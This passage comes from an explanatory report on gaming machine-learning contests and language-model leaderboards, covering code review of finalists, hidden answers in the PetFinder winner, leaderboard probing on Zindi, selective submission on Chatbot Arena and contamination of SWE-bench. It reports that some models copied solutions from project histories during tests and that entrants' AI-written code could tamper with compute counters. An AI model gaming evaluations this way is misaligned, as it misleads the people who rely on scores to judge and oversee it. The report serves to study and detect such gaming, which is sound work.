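Fresh tests are also hard to produce. The 101 targets in the 2024 CASP round came from 56 research groups in 15 countries, and CASP says good targets have become harder to find now that it concentrates on difficult cases. The answers can also take months to arrive.

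Changing the questions makes it hard to measure progress. Scores for protein complexes rose between the 2022 and 2024 CASP rounds, but the assessors thought slightly easier targets might explain part of the gain. Running an unchanged program on both sets of questions helps distinguish better methods from a change in difficulty. When the RNA contest replaced its public targets, the scores of AlphaFold 3 and Vfold fell along with those of the Kaggle teams, so the organisers concluded that the new targets were harder.

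## Reviewing finalists' code and methods

A score measures only how often an entry is right, even when nobody could have seen the questions in advance. To learn how the entry gets its answers and whether the team followed the rules, organisers read the code and write-up, retrain the model, test it in unusual ways and question the team. This takes skilled people many hours, so organisers usually do it only for entries in line for a prize.

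Code review can catch faults that a test on fresh data would miss. In the radio-telescope contest mentioned earlier, a program that worked out the labels from the timestamps would have scored just as well on new files prepared the same way, but it would have been useless at a real telescope. A reviewer who saw that the program used the timestamps would have spotted the problem.

### The write-up and the retrained model

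Reviewers can start with the team's written account, so they know what to expect in the code. The organisers of LNQ2023, a medical-imaging contest, made prizes conditional on a detailed technical report, the training code and a packaged program that produced the predictions. If a team reports choosing its settings by cross-validation, the code should contain that step, and it should lead to the settings in the final entry.

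Rerunning a finalist's trained model confirms only that it produced the submitted predictions. Retraining it from scratch also checks what data it was trained on. If a team secretly trained on the test answers, reviewers can't find them by reading the model's parameters, but a copy trained only on the permitted data will score lower.

The organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge, a contest in adapting language models with limited computing power, require teams to make every step reproducible, from the initial model onwards. They also limit training to 24 hours on one graphics card, which makes the training practical to repeat. In one contest, DrivenData retrained the winning models on non-anonymised data and used the results for the final ranking.

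A retrained model rarely gets exactly the same score, because of random seeds and differences between machines. In its rules for the *TAHMO Incoming Solar Radiation Prediction Challenge* (2026), the competition platform Zindi tells entrants to fix the seed and says it may move an entry to the rank that the entry's code reproduces. Reviewers can also retrain with several seeds. If five retrained models score between 80.1% and 80.7% and the team's submission scored 83%, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the gap.

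Retraining does not expose test-set tuning. A learning rate that the team chose because it raised the test score looks like any other in the code, and the retrained model will reproduce the inflated score.

### Stored answers and unexplained constants

Reviewers also search the entry for stored test answers. Suspicious signs include a table indexed by test-case number, a long string of characters that the program decodes, and a branch that runs only for certain inputs. File size doesn't reliably reveal them, because 1,000 yes-or-no answers fit into 125 bytes, about the length of one line of code.

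Legitimate entries also contain large files of numbers, such as the weights of a trained model. In the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, AIcrowd permits lookup tables and other precomputed data, but the organisers may disqualify an entry if they consider a file "not genuinely data". Reviewers can test a suspicious file by removing it and checking which predictions change. If only the predictions for known test cases get worse, the file probably contains their answers.

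A single unexplained number is harder to judge. Suppose a program multiplies all its predictions by 0.973. The team might have taken that figure from physics, estimated it from the training data or found it by trying values on the leaderboard. A reviewer can ask for the calculation, repeat it on the training data and try nearby values. If the score peaks sharply at 0.973 on the public cases but not on others, as happened with one team's setting in the Higgs boson contest, the team probably fitted the number to the public cases.

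### An entry that behaved differently on public networks

Public and private scores can differ by luck, as the random-split calculations for Kaggle showed, so reviewers also compare how a program behaves on the two sets of cases. In the ARC challenge, for example, AIcrowd scored each Phase 1 entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. An entrant on AIcrowd's forum noticed that submission 321819 used exactly the same amount of computing on every private network, but varying amounts on the public ones.

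Chance is a poor explanation. If the program had used an unusual amount of computing on ten of the 100 networks for reasons unrelated to which set they were in, the probability that all ten would be public is (50/100) × (49/99) × … × (41/91), or about 1 in 1,700. The program probably recognised the public networks and treated them differently, for example by looking up stored corrections or adjusting how much sampling it did on each.

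The pattern does not prove that the program stored answers, or that the special treatment improved its score. It might also come from a difference in how the platform ran or recorded the two sets. Even if the program recognised the public networks, the underlying method could still be good, and the entry's private score would be a reasonable guide to its quality.

The entrant also asked whether the rules allowed such tailoring. AIcrowd did not answer directly or comment on the submission. It replied that it used the private networks to monitor this kind of overfitting, and that only the later re-run on new networks would decide the prizes. That is a sensible answer for the score prizes, because a list of 50 known networks is useless on new ones. The organisers can remove the advantage without proving what the team intended.

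### Altered inputs and questions to the team

Reviewers can change an input in a way that should not affect the answer and check whether the program still works. In the ARC challenge, for instance, they could shuffle the neurons within a network's hidden layers while keeping all the connections intact. The network would still compute the same outputs, so a legitimate estimator should do about as well as before. A program that looked for an exact match with stored weights would no longer find one.

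Researchers have used a similar approach on language models entered in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). For the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a 2026 contest, the organisers used counterfactual evaluation, in which they changed a feature of a problem and checked whether the model responded as it should. They selected the highest-ranked model that passed all their checks and the highest-ranked one they found relying on a spurious pattern. Entrants then had to build tools to detect from a model's workings whether it was solving a given problem robustly.

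Failing such a test is not evidence of cheating, because a model can pick up a misleading pattern from its training data without its builders knowing. The result is still useful to anyone who plans to use the model.

Finally, reviewers can question the team. They might ask where a constant came from, what happens without it, or why the team rejected a simpler method. People who built a system can usually answer, and reviewers can check the answers by running the code. Hesitation alone proves little, since the person answering may not have written that part.

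### How ARC judges methods

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has to use judgement even to decide how much computing an entry used. In Phase 1, AIcrowd counted operations with its program flopscope, and counted each second of work done outside flopscope as 100 billion operations. Fast code could do more than that in a second, and the extra operations were not counted.

In AIcrowd's *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*, the organisers declined to set an automatic limit on how much of an entry's compute could come from outside flopscope, because legitimate supporting code takes up some of the time spent there. For prize contenders, they would read the logs and code together to estimate the true amount of arithmetic. They might then adjust or re-evaluate an entry, or disqualify it for deliberate evasion. ARC's decision would be final.

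The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has even more discretion over its prizes for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour methods that improve ARC's understanding of how to estimate a network's outputs from its weights. Heavy use of fine-tuned constants or sampling counts against a method, as do careful performance optimisation and opaque code optimised by a language model. ARC makes exceptions for sampling methods based on interesting structural observations, and for machine-written code that people can decipher.

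This makes sense given what ARC wants to learn, because a constant tuned on networks 256 neurons wide may lower the error at that width without explaining anything, and may be wrong for wider networks. But tuning a constant is not misconduct, and the guidelines do not affect the prizes for the best scores.

To compete for the algorithmic prize, a team submits a technical write-up of a single scored submission, so reviewers can compare the description with the code that produced the score. ARC encourages teams to use language models but wants them to say how much they did. If a team does not fully understand why its code works, it should label its explanation as a guess. ARC may skip an entry whose write-up makes dubious claims too confidently.

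### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The best-known penalty for test-set tuning came from a review of account records. ImageNet's organisers kept the answers to its test pictures on a server and allowed two submissions a week. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. The limit allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 submissions in five days in March.

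The organisers noticed the irregularities on May 14 and contacted the team three days later. They explained that the extra submissions could help the team pick the best of many very similar systems and use test results to decide which methods to develop further.

For a system with a 5% error rate on 100,000 test pictures, picking the best of 200 equally good versions with independent errors would lower the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points. This small gain could matter in a close competition. Using the test results to choose methods could have lowered the measured error further.

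On May 22, the organisers told Baidu's team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams', and asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. Team leader Ren Wu apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry, but he told AIwire (2015) that the team had not broken any rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

Reviewers who had only the team's code would probably have found nothing wrong, because a system tuned with 200 test scores can look just like one tuned on validation data.

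### Hidden answers in the PetFinder winner

In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified BestPetting, the winning team in a contest to predict how quickly people would adopt pets listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian website. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained answers for the test listings, probably by scraping a website, and hidden them in its program.

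The team disguised the code by encoding the answers and decoding them through many layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program replaced only about one prediction in ten, to keep the score believable. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, found the answers nine months after the contest, while helping PetFinder.my put the winning methods to use. He calculated that without the answers the entry would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly 100th.

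Vice gives the winning score as 0.912 out of 1, which does not fit the rest of its account. Correcting a tenth of the predictions removes only about a tenth of the error, so it should raise a score of 0.43 to about 0.5. A score near 0.5 would also help explain why the result did not raise more suspicion.

Kaggle permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a team member who appeared from the evidence to be the main culprit. He apologised, said he would return the $10,000 prize money and lost his job at the software company H2O.ai.

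This was a much more direct breach than test-set tuning, because the program contained the answers. Rerunning the program on the same listings would have reproduced the false score, but testing it on new listings would have shown that the score was false, since it had no stored answers for them.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook's million-dollar contest to detect manipulated videos ended in a dispute about data rights. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models by the deadline of March 31, 2020. Facebook then ran the models on 10,000 videos that entrants had never seen. Before announcing the winners on June 12, it disqualified the top two teams in the preliminary standings because they had used external data that the rules did not allow.

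Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020) describes the disqualification of All Faces Are Real, the team that had been in first place. The team had collected faces from YouTube videos licensed for commercial use and from a public collection of Flickr portraits. The contest allowed external data if it was free to everyone and the team using it announced it on the forum. But Facebook applied a further rule about the documentation of winning entries and asked for permission from the people in the pictures, whom the team had no way to identify.

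All Faces Are Real lost its claim to a prize, although Meta AI still lists the team seventh, presumably for another of its submissions. The team's original score may well have measured its model's performance accurately, since the reported breach did not involve tuning to the test set and nobody suggested that the team had seen the hidden videos.

The organisers had a legitimate reason to check data rights because they planned to release the winning code. But entrants had complained during the contest that the rules on external data were unclear. Selim Seferbekov, who became the official winner, had asked about YouTube videos and waited three months without an answer.

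According to Meta AI, researchers from universities in Oxford, Munich and Singapore tried to trick the winning models into making mistakes after the contest. The tests were meant to find weaknesses before the models' release and did not affect the ranking.

### Leaderboard probing in a 2026 contest

Zindi had to deal with test-set tuning in its TAHMO contest, which ran from April 1 to May 24, 2026. Entrants predicted missing sunlight measurements at African weather stations. Half of the score depended on bias, the average difference between the predicted and true values, and the other half on the typical size of the errors.

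Entrants could work out the bias at each station from the public leaderboard, as one of them explained in the forum thread *Is it really possible to achieve MBE<1 without multiple accounts?* (Uiziwi, 2026). Suppose there are 40 stations, and the bias score is the average size of their biases. The entrant first submits zeros for every station, then changes one station to 1,350. If that station's true average is 200, its bias rises from 200 to 1,150, and the overall score rises by 950/40 = 23.75. The entrant knows the 1,350 and the rise, so they can solve for the 200. Repeating this for every station takes 41 submissions, and Zindi allowed 100.

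The private leaderboard may have offered little protection. If Zindi split each station's measurements at random, the public and private halves would have nearly the same average, and a correction learned from one half would also work on the other. An organiser could avoid this by putting different stations or different months in the private half.

Some people also opened extra accounts. An entrant's post, *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), listed eight accounts that appeared to date from the same day, each with the maximum of ten submissions. One of the people listed replied that their account was older, and the entrant apologised. Zindi removed the accounts of users it considered guilty and put those users on probation. In *Community Update*, meganomaly (2026) reminded entrants that the penalty for a first offence is the loss of 2,000 ranking points and six months without prizes, and that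 the penalty for a second is a permanent ban.

*Winners of the TAHMO Incoming Solar Radiation Prediction Challenge are in!* (AJoel, 2026) describes how Zindi reviewed the top entrants' code. Some finishers in the top 20 lost their chance of a prize because they did not send theirs. For the rest, reviewers checked that the code reproduced the predictions, compared the entries with one another and with publicly shared submissions, and examined each team's validation and external data. They found that several entries owed a meaningful part of their public score to repeated leaderboard feedback, and took this into account in the final ranking. Zindi did not say which entries it had moved or by how much.

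Before the results came out, the entrant in third place on the leaderboard had argued in *A reflection on leaderboard probing and final evaluation* (2026) that the rules did not explicitly prohibit using leaderboard feedback, that people had discussed it openly, and that nobody had warned them to stop. Zindi's rules did let it disqualify entries for any practice it thought reduced a solution's value. But the objection is fair, because an entrant could reasonably have thought that a platform allowing 100 scored submissions expected people to learn from them.

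### When honest tuning looks like overfitting

The TAHMO entrants also disagreed about whether a low bias was evidence of probing. The eventual winner argued that a team could estimate each station's bias honestly by cross-validation on the training data. A rival who admitted to probing replied that such estimates had the wrong sign for about half the stations. After the results, a rival accused the winner of probing and disguising it with 500 engineered features, but offered no proof. Zindi had already ranked the winner first after a review that took probing into account.

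Code alone may not show whether a team derived a correction from the training data or from leaderboard scores, because both methods can produce the same line, such as one that adds 12 to every prediction for a particular station. Reviewers can try to derive the 12 from the training data. If they get a different number, such as −5, the team needs to explain the discrepancy. If they get 12, the team probably derived it honestly, although it could have tried many calculations until one matched the number it already knew from the leaderboard.

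Submission histories provide better evidence. A series of files that are zero everywhere except at one station is hard to explain as anything but probing. *Detecting multi-accounting, TAHMO edition* (2026), another entrant's post, suggests looking for accounts that correct unusual stations accurately without any such history, because they may have got the information from a second account. It also proposes measuring the similarity between files from different accounts, where 1 means the same pattern. The entrant's own models, built with different methods, had a similarity of about 0.95, so the post treats anything above 0.99 as suspicious.

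Exceeding such a threshold is a good reason to look more closely but weak grounds for a ban, because the threshold could catch innocent people. Two entrants who start from the same public code may submit nearly identical predictions, which is why Zindi's comparison with public submissions was useful.

### Code that is hard to read

Machine-written code makes reviews slower. NVIDIA reports that in March 2026 three language-model agents wrote more than 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments to help win a Kaggle contest. At that average of about 700 lines per experiment, a reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need about 70 hours to read a winning entry that combined 50 experiments. Reviewers also need to know about the discarded experiments, because the likely selection bias depends on how many versions the team compared and which data it used to compare them.

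A team may also unknowingly submit a forbidden shortcut that its coding agent wrote. In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers hold entrants responsible for any tampering with flopscope's count, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This gives teams a reason to check their own entries, and the organisers don't have to find out whether anyone on the team knew.

Organisers can use software to help review code. In Phase 2, AIcrowd runs automated checks on every submission. It may send flagged entries through further checks assisted by AI agents, and a person reviews whatever remains unresolved. An entry can appear on the leaderboard before these checks finish. The PetFinder case suggests that reviewers should also run the program on new inputs, because both people and software can miss disguised answers when they read the code.

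### Rules, publication and appeals

Many of these disputes would have been easier to settle if the organisers had written more specific rules before the contest. They could ban submissions designed to extract information about the hidden answers, while still letting entrants use leaderboard feedback to check whether a real model has improved. They could also specify what documentation external data needs, how closely a retrained model must match its original score, and who makes the final decision. Organisers still need some discretion, because nobody can list every trick in advance. The organisers of the LLM Efficiency Challenge, for example, reserve the right to disqualify teams for violating the spirit of its honour system even if they break no explicit rule.

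Publishing the code lets rivals help look for faults, and they have the skill and motive to find them. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) made open-source release a condition of winning a prize or appearing on the leaderboard. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* requires the top ten teams to publish their code to be included in the final ranking. Minixhofer called for a similar rule after the PetFinder case. The contest had required an open-source licence, but he pointed out that a team could meet this requirement without making its code public.

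Mandatory publication may keep out companies that want to protect their methods. It also doesn't show how a team chose its settings, so organisers should release submission histories as well. The entrant who proposed the similarity test suggested publishing everyone's prediction files and histories after the contest, which would let outsiders look for probing without seeing private code.

Accused entrants need a way to appeal. Zindi let entrants it had flagged for using several accounts submit the complete code behind their entries. Code can show that someone built a working system, but not that they used only one account, so an appeal should also let them see and answer the evidence about their accounts. The Deepfake Detection Challenge offered a million dollars in prizes, but its rules limited what an entrant could recover in a dispute to ten dollars of expenses. With so much money at stake,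 organisers could at least ask someone who took no part in the original decision to review it.

Because ARC awards separate prizes for scores and explanations, it can reward an original idea without ranking it above a more accurate entry. The organisers of a 2025 contest in tracking objects in space combined the two instead. According to *Challenge Results*, 80% of a team's final score came from its model's performance and 20% from the judges' rating of its technical report. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a team that trails by 0.05 in performance can still win if the judges rate its report more than 0.2 higher. The combined score encourages every team to explain its work, but readers who only want the most accurate model have to look up the performance scores separately.

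In a summary of the published methods from Phase 1 of the ARC challenge, jamesrahenry concludes that prizes for scores encourage entrants to keep their methods private, while prizes for contributions encourage them to publish. One entrant looked through 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that scored higher than their own, nearly all without any public explanation.

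## Selective submission and training on the test in language-model leaderboards

Competition organisers can ask finalists for their code and retrain their models. They can't do this with the leading commercial language models, because the developers keep the weights and training data secret. These developers train on text from much of the internet, where many benchmark questions and answers are public. They also often run the tests themselves and choose which scores to publish.

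A high rank helps to sell a model. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that AI labs use coding scores to promote new models and that companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives two examples of what these incentives can lead to. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, to be created, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The funding stayed secret until o3 came out, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

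### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, has no answer key that could leak. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes, or "battles", into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength π:

chance that model A beats model B = π_A/(π_A + π_B)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength. On the usual chess-style scale, a model wins about 64% of its battles against a model scoring 100 points lower, and about 51% against one scoring 10 points lower.

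In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site and recorded the anonymous models' answers to questions about their identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from universities. Another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. A provider could see every variant's score and publish only the best.

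Meta's public entry also differed from its downloadable model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version to the site.

### Luck or a better model?

Testing many variants and picking the best raises the top score partly through luck in the votes. To measure this luck, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

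The site's operator replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise (LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*). This is correct, since each interval extended about 20 points either way and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider exploits this noise by publishing the higher score.

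The two sides also disagree about how much a provider can gain. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, apparently in the same simulation. These results cannot both be right, since the best of 20 should score at least as high as the best of 10. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose this spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

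That estimate is plausible for luck alone, if it refers to 3,000 votes per variant. With 3,000 votes between two equally good models, the win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the Arena scale. The best of 50 equally good variants should then score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the excess would be about 25 points. Different visitors judge each variant, so the errors are nearly independent, unlike those of image classifiers tested on the same pictures.

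LMArena argues that the advantage from luck soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes. If the early votes stay in the score, an excess of 11 points at 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points at 6,000 votes and 1.1 points at 30,000.

Real differences between variants remain. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 is about 40 points better than the average one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the best variant's expected score is higher than an average variant's, but this would be true even if the votes measured quality perfectly, so the proof does not separate real differences from luck.

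A provider that tests 27 variants on LMArena and keeps the best has an advantage over an equally capable rival that enters only one. LMArena considers it a good thing that the site helps providers find their best model. The chosen model's rank may accurately reflect the preferences of Arena's visitors, but the model may suit them better than it suits other users.

LMArena says that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only after contacting the organisers in November 2024.

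Both sides have a commercial interest. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Arena sells AI labs private evaluations of unreleased models, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

### Training on Arena's data

Providers also receive data from the site that they can train on. A provider that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends it. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also allowed providers of unreleased models to receive up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data.

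LMArena disputes the 8.8% share that *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives for open models and puts it at 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models, and the paper's estimate rises to 38.6% when it includes models whose weights are public but whose other components are not.

Past prompts are useful for training because prompts recur. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, using another language model as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

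| Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. LMArena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so it does not show how much a model would gain on the live site. The experiment is also weak evidence of overfitting, because the model may have become better at answering the kinds of questions people ask chatbots, a useful skill that a multiple-choice exam does not measure.

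### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it introduced on September 18, 2025 is broader. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that visitors tested anonymously before its release now has a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes.

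The April 30, 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also address the Llama 4 problem. A provider that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

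"The Leaderboard Illusion" proposed publishing every private score and limiting each provider to, for example, three variants at a time. These were its two strongest proposals against selective submission, and Arena adopted neither. Providers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Readers can tell from the "preliminary" tag that a score may change, but not whether it was the best of 27 privately tested variants.

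A simple way to remove the luck would be to score a released model only on votes cast after its release. Arena can do this kind of recalculation, as it did in July 2026 when it updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes from July 1 onwards.

### How test questions get into training data

When a benchmark's questions are fixed, a model may also have seen the questions or answers during training. This contamination can happen without any intention to cheat. People post and discuss benchmarks online, including the answers, and developers collect those pages as training text. Sometimes the answers were public before the benchmark existed.

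SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a problem report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. But the programmers' original fixes were already public, in the kind of code collections that many developers train their models on.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it searched for memorised answers in three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview:

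1. For each task, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5, the task's ID, description, correct fix and tests.
2. GPT-5 questioned the target model over 15 turns, changing its approach in response to the replies.
3. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained.
4. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

All three models had memorised some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of its description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing, because its prompt included the requirement that the program not query a database when the username is missing. A good programmer could work out most of the fix from that. But the real fix also checked for a missing password, and GPT-5.2 included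 this check without a hint.

Faulty tasks provided another clue that models may have seen benchmark material during training. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A model with no earlier exposure to such a task would probably fail it, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its work on one of them included the detail that Django had added the setting the tests required in about version 4.1.

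The flaws also limit how high a model can legitimately score. About 82 of the 500 tasks had serious flaws, so a model that solved only the others would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Further gains would be hard to interpret, because a model could make them by remembering answers.

OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks that each model had memorised, so it is unclear how many points contamination added to the scores. The method also cannot prove that a model is uncontaminated. A model may benefit from an answer that it does not recite, and different questions might have elicited that answer.

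OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same search had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Those models found the answers during the test, so keeping them out of the training data would not have prevented the copying.

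Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. It would include checks for leaks, the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because readers could see whether the ranking depends on the faulty tasks.

### Testing for contamination with new questions

Evaluators can also look for contamination by writing new questions and checking whether scores fall. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems modelled on the GSM8K benchmark. Some model families scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the strongest models lost little.

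This method works worst for strong models. Suppose a model would get a share *a* of the questions right unaided and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*. Then

expected score = *a* + *m*(1 − *a*)

Memorising 10% of the answers raises a model's score from 40% to 46%, but raises a score of 80% only to 82%, because the stronger model already answered most of those questions correctly. If the old and new tests have 1,000 questions each, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Chance could easily produce a 2-point difference, while the weaker model's 6-point gain would probably be detectable.

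New questions may also be harder than the old ones, as happened when researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet. To check, evaluators can give both sets to people, or to models trained before the original questions appeared. If those older models lose as many points on the new questions as recent models do, contamination is unlikely to be the cause.

Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator might change the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem, so that a model that had memorised the original answer would get the new version wrong. But a lower score on the rewritten questions can also mean that the model is easily confused by unfamiliar wording. And a model trained on many rewritten versions may pass, even though its developer prepared it specifically for that benchmark.

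Developers can search their own training text for test questions, which outsiders usually cannot do. An exact search misses paraphrases and translations. OpenAI recommends protecting published test files with passwords and marking them with canary strings, distinctive text that developers can search for to find the files and filter them out. Canary strings only work if developers do this filtering and people who copy the questions leave the strings in.

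### Practising the type of task

Developers can also raise a score without training on any test questions. If a benchmark consists of school arithmetic problems, they can generate thousands of similar problems and train the model on those. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues with naming this practice "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the model still has to solve each test question.

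If a model has been trained on questions like those in a benchmark, testing it on new questions of the same type will not reveal this. The training may not be a problem, because a company that wants a model to answer such questions now has one that does it better. It becomes misleading when people treat the score as a measure of broader ability, or compare the model with one that was not trained this way.

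Branford and Kraft discuss the suspicion that developers choose training examples so close to SWE-bench's tasks that the effect resembles memorisation. A practice problem that differs from a test question only in a variable's name would count as contamination for most purposes.

Evaluators can compare models more fairly by training every model on the same practice tasks before the test, if the developers allow it. Otherwise, evaluators can test the same skill in an unfamiliar format. If a model solves arithmetic word problems but fails when the same sums appear in a shopping receipt, the benchmark score overstates what it has learned.

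### How many datasets a developer would have to train on

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets, so a developer may be able to reach the top by training on only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum number of datasets each model would need to train on to reach the top of two suites, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They assumed that training on a dataset raises a model's score on it to 100% and does not change its other scores.

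The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. They compared four rules:

- **Mean score:** the model with the highest average score wins.
- **Median score:** the model with the highest middle score wins.
- **Pairwise majority:** the winner must equal or beat each rival on at least half the datasets.
- **Mean win rate:** for each dataset, the leaderboard calculates the share of models that a model equals or beats, then averages these shares.

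The table shows how many datasets the median model would have to train on.

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BBH (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the mean-score rule, a developer can raise a model's rank by improving only its worst subjects. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 5 points over 57 subjects, so it needs 57 × 5 = 285 more points to draw level. If it scores 40% on each of its five weakest subjects, perfect scores on those five would add 5 × 60 = 300 points and put it ahead.

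Mean win rate limits how much each subject can contribute, because a model can do no better than first place, however large its lead. A model with an average win rate of 50% gains about 50 percentage points on each subject where it moves into first place. To catch a leader averaging 90%, it needs to move into first place on roughly four fifths of the subjects.

A model already near the top is a more realistic threat than the median model. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could reach first place under the mean-score rule by training on at most five subjects. Under either pairwise majority or mean win rate, only one model (5%) could, and it must be the existing leader. On BBH, about 22 models could reach the top this way under mean win rate, but only about 15 could under pairwise majority, so mean win rate is not always the safest rule against strong contenders.

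Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little practical protection, because they solved the problem exactly for both suites with standard optimisation software, and a developer could do the same.

The results are most relevant to a developer who deliberately chooses a few datasets to avoid detection. Accidental contamination may well affect the whole suite, because the datasets are usually published together. In that case, the ranking rule makes little difference. Training on one dataset might raise scores on similar ones, which would reduce the number of datasets the developer needs to train on. Imperfect memorisation would increase that number.

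A model's mean win rate changes when other models join or leave the comparison. Partly for this reason, the organisers of HELM, a family of language-model benchmarks, chose the mean score instead for their HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025.

### Test set-ups adapted to a model

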